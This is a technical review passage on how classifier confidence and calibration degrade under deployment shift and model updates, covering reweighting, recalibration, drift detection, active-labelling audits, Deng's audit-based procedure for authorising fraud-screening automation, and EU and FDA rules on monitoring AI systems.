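Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients with a disease and 90% of those without it. At a referral hospital where half the patients have the disease, 90% of its "yes" answers are right. At a screening clinic where 10% have it, the model gives 90 correct "yes" answers and 90 wrong ones per 1,000 patients, so only half are right. The share of "no" answers that are right rises from 90% at the hospital to 98.8% at the clinic.

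Finally, the relation between input and outcome can change:

$$P_{\text{new}}(D \mid X) \ne P_{\text{old}}(D \mid X)$$

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a patient with a lung disease will need intensive care, and a new drug then halves that risk. Patients have the same kinds of records as before, but the model's predictions are now too high.

If the model stays the same, a change in the mix of inputs does not affect $\eta(x)$, the true chance that the model's answer to $x$ is right. The other two shifts usually change $\eta(x)$.

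### When only the mix changes

Local estimates have a real advantage when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose types A and B, with accuracies of 95% and 65%, go from equal shares to 20% and 80% of cases. Accuracy at a confidence of 0.80 is now $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.71$. With a deferral a quarter as bad as an error:

| | Labelled data, 50:50 | Place of use, 20:80 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a confidence of 0.80 | 80% | 71% |
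| Average of correct local scores | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Cost per case, accept everything | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Cost per case, defer everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost per case, defer only type B | 0.15 | 0.21 |

A global map fitted to the old data still leaves a score of 0.80 unchanged, which is now 9 percentage points too high. With new labels, the team could refit the map, but this would lower every score to 0.71, below the threshold of 0.75, and the system would defer everything. Correct local scores of 0.95 and 0.65 need no new labels and give the lowest loss.

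The staffing plan becomes less adequate because the share of cases sent to reviewers rises from 50% to 80%. If reviewers get tired, their accuracy may also fall.

### What breaks the local estimate

The advantage disappears for inputs like type C, which had no labels. It can also disappear for inputs with plenty of labels, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method averages over all inputs that the learned map places together.

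Suppose type B consists of two subtypes that the map doesn't separate. The model is right on 85% of one and 45% of the other, and the labelled data contain equal numbers of each, so the local estimate of 65% is correct on average. If the harder subtype grows to 80% of type B, accuracy falls to $0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.53$, but the estimate remains 65%. When the mix of cases changes, the estimate stays correct only if the model's error is the same throughout the neighbourhood or the mix within the neighbourhood stays the same.

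A correction that helps on the labelled data can do harm in use if the model's accuracy on a type of case has changed. Suppose accuracy on type A falls from 95% to 70%. The raw confidence of 0.80 is then 10 points too high, and the corrected score of 0.95 is 25 points too high, so the correction worsens the expected Brier score for type A by 0.0525.

### Evidence that confidence stops identifying errors

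Deferral can still work when calibration is poor if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether this holds for satellite and aerial images. They put a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained networks, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

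On clear images, dropping the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy. As the images got worse, this gain shrank to zero, and for a few encoders it turned slightly negative. Part of the decline occurs because the largest possible gain falls with accuracy. If accuracy is $a$, even a perfect ranking gains only $a/0.9 - a = a/9$ by dropping 10% of answers.

Lehmann and colleagues also measured the area between the actual curve of error against acceptance rate and the curve for a perfect ranking. With a random ranking, this excess error would be $-a \ln a$, which gives a useful comparison:

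| | No cloud | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Excess error, ranked by confidence | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess error, random ranking | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the average accuracies. By this estimate, ranking by confidence removes about three quarters of the excess error on clear images, half at level 3 and less than a third at level 5. Confidence becomes much less useful at higher levels, but it is still better than chance on average.

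Older corrections didn't help much. For encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling fitted on clear images left expected calibration error (ECE) at cloud level 3 practically unchanged, at 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. A more elaborate Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Testing on clear images was also a poor way to choose an encoder, because the rank correlation between encoders' calibration on clear images and at cloud level 3 was only 0.07.

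These corruptions are artificial, and at the highest level cloud covers the whole image. Rabanser and Papernot tested a natural change, using a version of Camelyon17 in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The model's ranking moved further from a perfect ranking, so abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases. The experiment is also in Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Because the experiment covers one change of hospital, it shows that the problem can arise in medical images but not how often.

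A threshold can also miss its target when the data has not shifted. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a preregistered test of a small language model that answers questions about office tasks, such as how to handle an invoice or a security alert. The system was meant to accept confident answers and defer the rest, with errors in at most 10% of the answers it accepted. On the data used to set the threshold, the error rate was 9.2% for the released model and 8.7% for a retrained copy. On new cases from the same source, the rates were 14.0% and 10.3%.

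Nandakishore traces both misses to using the same cases to fit an isotonic regression and to choose the threshold. The regression had partly overfitted those cases, so the threshold looked safer than it was. If a single temperature had been used instead of the regression, the released model would have had an error rate of 10.0% on the new cases. The misses are therefore evidence about how to set a threshold rather than about deployment shift.

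An exploratory test in the same study did involve a shift. Nandakishore wrote 24 new documents and asked the released model whether 120 claims about them were supported. Accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 85.8% on the original yes-or-no questions. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 59% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few claims. No confidence threshold brought the error rate down to 10%. The new task also differed somewhat from the old one, so the figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

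Confidence can change in the right direction but by too little. When Nandakishore removed the message thread from customer-service cases, accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, but average confidence fell by only 0.11.

### Failures that look familiar

Deferring inputs that lie far from the labelled ones works only if the model's representations of unfamiliar inputs differ from those of familiar ones. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Picking the Right Image to Classify* that this condition often fails in teledermatology, where patients send in photographs of their skin. A photograph taken from an unusual angle or in poor light is still a valid clinical image. The model can misdiagnose it even when its representation is typical, and a check for outliers then misses it.

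Experiments by Gröger and colleagues support this indirectly. They took cases with several images and tried to pick one that the model would classify correctly. Across six datasets and nine pretrained networks, a perfect choice would have raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false diagnoses, by 19.6 points over a random choice. Choosing the image closest to the typical image of its predicted class raised the score by only 2.4 points, choosing by confidence raised it by 3.7, and combining the two raised it by 4.4.

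Distance was more useful when the images clearly differed in kind. On a dataset that paired ordinary photographs with close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, using distance gained 7.1 of a possible 19.0 points. None of these experiments tested whether a distance check can separate familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, which deferral would require.

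Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud, noise and blur changed the representations less in encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images than in those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Yet the satellite and aerial encoders lost at least as much accuracy and were more overconfident. A local estimate based on such a stable representation could place a clouded image among clear ones and assign it their high accuracy. The link between stable representations and overconfidence is only a correlation, and Panopticon, an encoder with a stable representation, was the least overconfident of all.

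Distance checks, including neighbourhood mass, can also make the opposite error and flag familiar cases as unfamiliar. Akhtar and Tanveer note that outlier scores may do this when familiar cases are hard, which would send those cases to reviewers for the wrong reason.

### Thresholds that carried over

Some thresholds hold up on new data. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks medical summaries written by language models. It shows the clinician source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. The researchers set its thresholds so that, on average, it would fail to show at most 15% of the true omissions in a document.

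They then applied the thresholds from each of five datasets to the other four. The average stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. This is encouraging because the datasets ranged from short radiology reports to long hospital records and scientific articles.

The thresholds transferred to other datasets because they had a wide safety margin. On the datasets they were set on, they left only 2% to 10% of omissions unshown. To achieve that margin, the system had to show clinicians 62% to 72% of all source sentences on the three datasets with the longest documents. Performance could also worsen without crossing the limit. Thresholds set on radiology reports left 10.4% of omissions unshown in doctor–patient conversations, twice the share left by thresholds set on conversations.

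A separate check for unsupported statements had a smaller margin. Bedi and colleagues set its threshold on shorter discharge records and tested it on longer ones. The check missed at least one unsupported sentence in 17.5% of the summaries, above the limit of 15%. Longer documents give the model more opportunities for error. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to any of these transfers, and a team can't know in advance how large a margin it will need.

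### Reweighting the old labels

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a team can give more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. The weight of an input is

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

For the change from 50:50 to 20:80, type A cases get a weight of 0.4 and type B cases 1.6. The weighted accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.65 = 0.71$, the correct figure for the new mix. A team can estimate the weights without new outcomes by training a classifier to tell equal numbers of old and new inputs apart. If the classifier gives an input a probability $q$ of being new, that input's weight is $q/(1-q)$.

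Reweighting can also repair a neighbourhood whose internal mix has changed. The local estimate becomes

$$\hat\delta_w(x) = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,K_\sigma(x, x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)\,K_\sigma(x, x_i)}$$

Weighting the two subtypes of type B by 0.4 and 1.6 lowers the estimated accuracy from 65% to the correct 53%. But a team couldn't compute these weights from the map, because it mixes the subtypes together. The team would need the full input or other information that distinguishes the subtypes.

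Large weights make an estimate noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 labelled cases split equally between types A and B, the change to 20:80 gives an effective sample size of 735. The loss is much greater if only 10 of the 1,000 labelled cases are type B but half the cases in use are. Each type B case then has a weight of 50, and the effective sample size is about 40. The margin of error for an accuracy near 80% grows from about 2.5 percentage points to 12. For a local estimate, the same formula applies to the products $w(x_i)K_\sigma(x,x_i)$, and the variance is at most $1/(4n_{\text{eff}})$ if the map and the weights are fixed in advance.

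Reweighting depends on two strong assumptions. The relation between inputs and outcomes must be unchanged, and every kind of input in use must also occur in the labelled data. Type C has no labelled cases, so its weight would be infinite and there would be nothing to apply it to.

Weighting cases by outcome instead can show how much a result depends on how common each outcome is. When Nandakishore reweighted the cases so that every possible answer to a question was equally common, the released model's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 68.8%.

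### Detecting drift

Drift detection compares recent cases with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. The simplest monitors track inputs or confidence scores, so they need no outcomes. Local scores can reveal changes that raw scores miss. In the change from 50:50 to 20:80, every raw confidence remains 0.80, so a monitor of raw scores does not detect the change, but the average local score falls from 0.80 to 0.71, in line with accuracy.

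Shifts are also easier to detect in a batch than in a single case. A slight difference in lighting may go unnoticed in one photograph but become noticeable across a thousand. Finding a shift could prompt a team to investigate, but it wouldn't identify which answers are wrong. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representation to detect shifts, but leave open whether this would produce better-calibrated predictions.

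An alarm doesn't measure how much harm a change does. The change to 20:80 would trigger a sensitive monitor even though correct local estimates remain valid, while a new drug that changes patients' risk but not their records would trigger no alarm. Detecting the drug's effect takes recent outcomes, as the two-worlds proof implies. With those outcomes, a team could track the average residual of the corrected score within each neighbourhood, which should stay close to zero.

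### Recalibrating on local data

With labels from the new site, a team can fit the correction again. If the outcome has become more or less common, changing one number may be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, use

$$g_b(p) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a medical event. They choose $b$ so that the average prediction matches the event's frequency among local patients. In the screening-clinic example, the right value is $b = \log(1/9) \approx -2.2$, which turns a 90% chance of disease into 50% and a 10% chance into 1.2%.

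Probabilities that are better on average can still lead to worse decisions. Li and colleagues applied this correction to patients with lung cancer, about 23% of whom had the event. A conformal method released patients without review if it could rule out the event at an error level of 10%. After the correction, the system sent fewer patients to review, but some of the extra patients it released had the event.

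The overall guarantee allows errors to be concentrated among patients with the event. If 10% of all patients may be errors and 22.8% have the event, then up to $0.10/0.228 \approx 44\%$ of patients with the event could be among the errors. Most of the patients used to set the threshold are also event-free. Li and colleagues tried a separate threshold for patients with the event, but it reduced dangerous releases only by sending nearly everyone back to review. At an error level of 10%, this method can rule the event out only if the labelled data include at least nine patients with the event, which requires about 40 patients in all at that frequency.

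Those nine patients must also be separate from those used to fit $b$ and those used to test the result. Li and colleagues keep the three sets apart, which avoids the reuse of data that spoiled Nandakishore's threshold. CARE needs at least 19 local documents to set its omission thresholds with 95% confidence. Meeting these minimums makes each method usable but doesn't keep the review workload low.

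Estimating a new miscalibration field takes far more labels than estimating overall accuracy. With 200 local cases and an accuracy near 80%, a team can estimate overall accuracy to within about 5.5 points. If the cases are divided evenly among 20 kinds, the margin for each kind is about 25 points. One compromise is to keep the old field and adjust every score by the same amount, which works if the shift changed the error equally everywhere. If accuracy fell by 20 points for type A and not at all for type B, and the two are equally common, lowering every score by 10 points would leave type A's scores 10 points too high and type B's 10 points too low.

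### When the model itself changes

An update to the model can invalidate an old field even if the cases stay the same. The new model can get different answers right and have different levels of confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that some models were overconfident almost everywhere, while others had separate regions of overconfidence and underconfidence on the same dataset. They didn't test updates, but these differences are a good reason not to transfer a field from one model to another.

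Suppose an update raises accuracy on type B from 65% to 90%, and the new model correctly gives those cases a confidence of 0.90. The old correction of −0.15 would lower that confidence to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would defer every type B case, although the model now gets 90% of them right. If another update lowered both accuracy and confidence on type A to 80%, the old type A correction of +0.15 would raise the confidence to 0.95 and hide the decline.

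The learned map may fail too, because a new version of the model can have quite different hidden states for the same question. The old map could then place the question among unrelated cases.

Repairing the field often takes less work after a model update than after a move to a different hospital. If the team has kept its labelled questions and their correct answers, it can run the new model on them, recompute the residuals and train a new map. Multiple-choice questions need no new human labels, but free-text answers need to be graded again because the new model writes different ones.

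CARE shows that a model update can greatly increase the reviewing workload. Bedi and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the summaries and repeated the grading and calibration for each new model. Errors stayed within the limit, but on doctor–patient conversations the share of summary sentences flagged as possibly unsupported rose from 13.7% with Llama-3.3-70B to 62.0% with GPT-5. A team making that change would have had to recalibrate to have any guarantee for the new summaries, and would then have needed far more time for reviewing.

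## Further tests, new labels and audits

Recalibrating a system after it moves to a new setting or its model is updated takes new labels, and a team has to choose which cases to label. The team also has to choose which cases to test further, since another test may cost less than handing the case to a person. A second scan helps only the patient who gets it, while 20 new labels for one kind of case can change how the system handles every later case of that kind.

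### When a further test is worth its price

Without a test, the best available choice on a case loses $\min(1-\eta, c)$, the smaller of the chance of error and the loss from deferring. A test result $t$ changes the chance that the model is right from $\eta$ to $\eta_t$. The value of the test is the expected saving:

$$V = \min(1-\eta,\; c) - E\bigl[\min(1-\eta_t,\; c)\bigr]$$

A test is worth buying if $V$ exceeds its price.

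Take a type B case, with an accuracy of 65% and $c = 0.25$. Deferring it costs 0.25. Suppose a test costing 0.05 splits such cases into two equal halves, one in which the model is right 90% of the time and one in which it is right 40% of the time. The system accepts the first half and defers the second, so the total is

$$0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.225$$

This is less than 0.25, so the test is worth buying. At any price above 0.075 it would not be.

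A test that can't change the decision has no value, however informative it is. For example, if a test split type B into halves with accuracies of 70% and 60%, the system would still defer both. The 90/40 test, which adds a loss of 0.05, is worth using only if the loss from deferring, $c$, is between 0.20 and 0.50. Below that range, deferring every type B case gives a lower expected loss, and above it, accepting them all does.

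Local estimates help a team decide which cases to test. In the example, the test gives a favourable result for 69% of the model's right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. If the same rates hold for type A, an unfavourable result would lower the accuracy of a type A case from 95% to 87%. That is still above the threshold of 0.75, so testing type A is a waste. But a team that sees only the uncorrected confidence of 0.80 can't tell the types apart, and would calculate that the test is worth running on every case.

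| Policy | Cost per case |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.20 |
| Test everything, defer after an unfavourable result | 0.183 |
| Accept type A, defer type B | 0.15 |
| Accept type A, test type B | 0.1375 |

All of this assumes that someone has measured how reliable the model is after each test result, but nobody has done this for an unlabelled kind of case like type C.

### A second model as the test

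Asking another model is an easy test, and agreement between two models feels reassuring, but the value of that agreement depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose type B cases are yes-or-no questions, and the second model confirms 80% of the first model's right answers.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers the second model repeats | 20% | 60% |
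| How often the models agree | 59% | 73% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 88% | 71% |
| Value of the check | 0.078 | 0 |

When the models share blind spots, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Accuracy after agreement is 71%, still below the threshold, so the system defers every case whatever the second model answers. The check stops affecting decisions once the second model repeats about half of the first one's errors.

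Models that went through similar training may well make the same mistakes. Tang and Chen attribute much of the overconfidence of medical models to the standard step of training them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A team can run two models on labelled cases and count the mistakes they share. A test that uses different information, such as a blood sample or a phone call to the cardholder, is less likely to repeat a model's error.

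### Three ways to spend new labels

The same reasoning applies to a kind of case. Suppose the model's accuracy on some kind is either 70% or 90%, with equal odds. Without labels, the best policy is to accept such cases, at an average loss of 0.20. Labeling 20 cases and accepting the kind only if at least 15 answers are right lowers the average loss to about 0.186. If each label adds as much loss as a deferral, 0.25, the 20 labels add 5, which the improvement offsets after about 360 cases. Labeling is therefore worthwhile for a kind that occurs 10,000 times a year, but not for one that occurs 50 times a year unless errors there are unusually harmful.

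A team rarely knows which kinds of cases need attention, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to label. It could pick cases where the estimated calibration error is high, cases where the neighbourhood mass is low, or a random sample of the cases the system accepts.

Labelling more cases where the estimated error is high checks whether those regions really are bad, since a search for bad regions also finds some by chance. But these labels often have little effect on decisions. In the running example, the team already has 500 labels for type B, which put its accuracy between about 61% and 69%, and another hundred wouldn't raise the accuracy estimate above 75%. The system also defers type B, so reviewers supply new labels there anyway. This approach also never labels regions where the estimated error is wrongly close to zero.

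Labelling cases where the mass is low can reveal an unlabelled type if the learned map places that type away from familiar cases. It misses type C if the map places type C among type A cases. It may also use up the labelling budget on oddities, such as garbled inputs that rarely recur.

Labelling a random sample of accepted cases doesn't depend on the map or the score. Suppose the system accepts 500 type A cases and 100 type C cases out of every 1,100. The corrected scores imply an error rate of 6.7% among the accepted cases, but the true rate is 14.2%. An audit of 200 random accepted cases would put the rate between roughly 9% and 19%, enough to show that the scores are wrong. About 20 of the 28 errors in the sample would be type C, so someone who read the errors might notice what they have in common.

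| Problem | Label where estimated error is high | Label where mass is low | Label accepted cases at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type B's estimated error is mostly noise | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it, because the system defers type B |
| Type C lies far from all labels | Finds it only by luck | Finds it | Finds it if the system accepts enough of it |
| Type C lies among type A cases | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if it is common enough |
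| Accuracy on type A has fallen | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

Random audits are slow at finding rare problems. If type C made up one in 1,000 accepted cases, a team would need about 3,000 random labels for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the team can identify a small group in advance, targeted labelling needs far fewer labels. But only random audits cover cases where nobody expects problems, so part of any labelling budget should go to random audits.

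### Letting confidence guide the labelling

Labelling doubtful cases more often makes the labelled sample unrepresentative, but a team can correct for this if it knows how likely it was to label each case. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine a model's predictions for all cases with labels for a few. Applied to a model's own accuracy over $n$ cases, their estimate is

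$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) + \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of labelling case $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the team labels it and 0 if not. The formula adds a weighted average of the residuals to the average confidence. A labelled case that had a 10% chance of being labelled counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar cases that weren't labelled.

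On average $\xi_i/\pi_i$ equals 1, so the estimate is unbiased even if the confidence scores are badly wrong. Suppose a team has 500 cases each of types A and B, with corrected scores of 0.95 and 0.65, and labels 6.25% of type A and 13.75% of type B, or about 31 and 69 cases. The plain accuracy in this sample would be 74%, below the true 80%, because type B is overrepresented. The weighted estimate averages 80%. If accuracy on type A had since fallen to 70%, the weighted estimate would average 67.5%, which is still correct even though the type A scores would be far too high.

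Poor confidence doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make it very noisy. With $r$ for a case's residual and $\pi$ for its chance of a label, the variance that Zrnic and Candès derive comes to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,E\!\left[\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\; r^2\right]$$

A large residual on a case with a tiny $\pi$ adds a huge term. The variance is lowest when $\pi$ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared residual.

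A common shortcut is to label cases in proportion to their estimated chance of error. That chance is 35% for type B and 5% for type A, so the shortcut would label type B seven times as often. With 100 labels for 1,000 cases, the variance would be 16% higher than with random labelling. Labelling type B 2.2 times as often, as above, is almost exactly optimal and makes the variance 12% lower than with random labelling. These rates come from allocating half the labelling budget at random and half by the shortcut.

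*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) develops a way to mix uncertainty-based labelling with random labelling. In one test, the researchers estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate using a model whose uncertainty scores were poor because it was trained on little data. Labelling by uncertainty alone did worse than labelling at random. Their method estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and moves towards random labelling when they are bad. With enough data and a good estimate of the errors, it does at least as well as either approach alone.

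Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* to quantities based on comparisons between cases rather than averages over single cases. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model's stated confidence determined which texts people should label. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a smaller model guided the choice of questions for testing a larger one. On a revised version of the exam benchmark MMLU, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 random ones.

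In *Pro-Active Inference*, the most thorough recent test, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each new case to label from all those still unlabelled and update the model after every label. On seven datasets where the confidence intervals were about as reliable as intended, their method needed fewer labels than plain random sampling on five and more on two. Combining random labels with the model's predictions beat it on three of the seven. On those three, the updates made the predictions worse, at least at first, and freezing the model improved the results.

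Wu and colleagues set aside an eighth dataset, of card payments, because the method failed there. Only 223 of 142,404 payments were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of payments, intervals meant to contain the true fraud rate 95% of the time contained it 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for random labelling. They suspect that confident mistakes are part of the reason. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so the method seldom chose them for labelling. A run that misses them all underestimates the fraud rate and produces an interval that is too narrow. An audit guided by confidence can therefore itself give false reliability when the model's errors are rare and made with high confidence, as they often are in high-stakes uses.

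### Weighting audits in a working system

Pinterest uses weighted audits to monitor a system that screens images and their accompanying text for low quality (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PINSIEVE*). Simple models decide the easy items, and a model that uses both images and text scores the rest. Items with low scores pass automatically, and the others go to human reviewers. Reviewers therefore label nearly everything the system escalates, but only an audited sample of what it passes.

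The miss rate is the share of bad items that pass automatically. To estimate it, PinSieve weights each labelled item by $1/q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability that someone would label it:

$$\widehat{\text{miss rate}} = \frac{\text{weighted number of bad items among those passed}}{\text{weighted number of bad items overall}}$$

Suppose reviewers find 100 bad items among the escalated ones, and an audit of 5% of the passed items finds 2 more. Each audited item represents 20 passed items, so the system passed an estimated 40 of 140 bad items, or about 29%. A team that ignored this weighting would calculate 2/102, or about 2%, and greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

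The weighted estimate depends heavily on a few audits. With one bad item instead of two, it would be 17%, and with three it would be 38%. Gao and colleagues therefore cap extreme weights, which reduces noise but tends to understate misses among the items that auditors sample least. The method requires a record of each item's audit probability from the time of the decision, and it can't work for items that had no chance of an audit.

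After the new model went into use, the share of items in this difficult group that passed automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Review productivity rose by 25.7%. These results come from a live system, which is rare in this field, but Gao and colleagues give no margin of error for the miss rate.

They also tested which labelled items to use for retraining. If the lower-scoring half of items had passed automatically, a model retrained only on items it had got wrong would have missed 72% of the bad ones, compared with 16% after retraining on a random selection. In a longer test over six months of data, a controlled mixture of representative, uncertain and recent items did best. The mixture stayed close to the natural share of bad items and the usual spread of scores. Its average miss rate was 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for random selection and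 21.7% without retraining. Using only known errors can therefore harm retraining as well as make audits uninformative.

### Deng's procedure for authorising automation

A measured error rate still leaves open whether a system should be allowed to act alone today. The two-worlds proof rules out any guarantee from past records without an assumption about change. Deng builds a procedure around such an assumption, for the bank in that proof:

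1. Select payments for audit at random, with a fixed and known probability.
2. Use only the audits whose outcomes have had time to arrive.
3. For each possible score threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen beforehand, and compute the average age of the evidence.
4. Compute an upper bound on the past error rate and add an allowance for change since then. The threshold passes only if the sum is within the bank's limit.
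5. Choose the passing thresholds that automate the most payments. If none passes for an action, switch that action off.
6. If the approval and blocking ranges overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send all other payments to analysts, and count audits of automated payments as part of their workload.

The test in step 4 is

$$U(k, n) + L \times \text{average age} \le \alpha$$

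where $U(k,n)$ is the upper bound after $k$ errors in $n$ audits, $L$ is the fastest rise in the error rate that the bank considers possible, and $\alpha$ is its limit. Someone must set $L$ before seeing the audit errors. Old evidence uses up part of the limit and leaves less room for statistical uncertainty. With a limit of 2% and no errors, a single test at 95% confidence takes 149 audits. If the allowance uses up half the limit, it takes 299, and if it uses up the whole limit, no number is enough. Deng's procedure needs more than this because it spreads its permitted chance of a mistake over many thresholds and dates.

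On one day in the online-payment data, the bank had 6,643 usable audits, with an average age of 15 days. They included 85 errors, a rate of 1.28%. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the limit of 2%. With no allowance for change in the error rate, the procedure automatically approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. Later records showed that 41 of the approved payments, or 1.48%, were fraudulent. The approval threshold would have failed if the bank had allowed for the error rate to rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

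Deng tested the procedure on three sets of past transactions, first assuming that the error rate doesn't change at all ($L = 0$):

| Data | Automated | Reviewed by people | Limit on fraud among approvals | Actual fraud among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% | 2% | 1.9% |

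Automation and review add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some automated payments.

Deng simulated the random audits and the delays before outcomes arrived, and no analysts took part, so these figures show what the procedure could do rather than what a bank achieved. Setting $L$ to zero also makes no allowance for a rising error rate, which is the difficulty the procedure is meant to handle. Allowing for a rise of 1% of the limit per period (0.02 percentage points a day for online payments) reduces automation to 53.0%, 40.5% and 73.8%. Allowing for a rise of 10% of the limit per period stops automation in all three cases.

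More auditing doesn't always reduce the total review workload. For online payments, audit rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% led to total review workloads of 27%, 23%, 30% and 38%. The bank needs enough audits to justify automation, but the audits themselves add to the analysts' work. Average workloads also hide the heaviest periods. On the card data, analysts had to review every payment in at least 5% of the simulated periods.

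The weakest point is the choice of $L$. In a separate simulation, Deng set the current error rate 5% above the limit, so that any authorisation would be a mistake. With the correct allowance, the procedure wrongly authorised automation at most 4.1% of the time. This rose to up to 61% with half the correct allowance, and to nearly 100% with none. Too large an allowance is safe, but it makes the procedure refuse almost everything. Deng also tried to estimate $L$ from past audits, but they were too sparse to give a useful figure.

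The guarantee also covers only the average error rate within each score range. Suppose the limit is 10% and type C makes up 2% of accepted cases, with an error rate of 60%. If the rest are type A, the overall error rate is 6.1%, so the procedure would authorise the whole range given enough audits. A bank could run the procedure separately for groups it can name, but each group would need enough audits of its own.

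The most useful feature of Deng's procedure is still that it sends cases back to people when the evidence is too sparse or too old, and records the reason. A local correction, by contrast, produces a score for any input.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The Act's 2024 text makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a system like the one Deng describes would probably not count as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Missing technical standards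 were one reason for the delay, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly bought time.

On the matters discussed here, the 2024 text sets these duties for high-risk systems:

- **Subgroups:** providers must examine their data for possible bias and, where appropriate, state how the system performs for particular groups of people.
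- **Uncertainty:** providers must declare accuracy levels and known limitations. The Act doesn't specifically demand a calibrated confidence for each answer.
- **Human oversight:** people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an answer.
- **Monitoring:** providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life.

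None of these duties fixes a number of labels, an audit rate or a rule for deferral.

United States law requires makers of medical devices to report, among other things, deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The Food and Drug Administration also issues nonbinding guidance. Its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommended reporting results for subgroups with their statistical uncertainty, assessing how people and the device perform together where relevant, and planning to monitor performance after release.

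In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. Discussion papers have even less legal force than guidance. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed risk assessment considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

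Organisations that have to monitor their AI systems will find many proposed tools but little evidence of how well those tools work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and record-keeping for AI systems. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use or over long periods. The tools also rarely connected a warning from a running system to a person responsible for acting on it.
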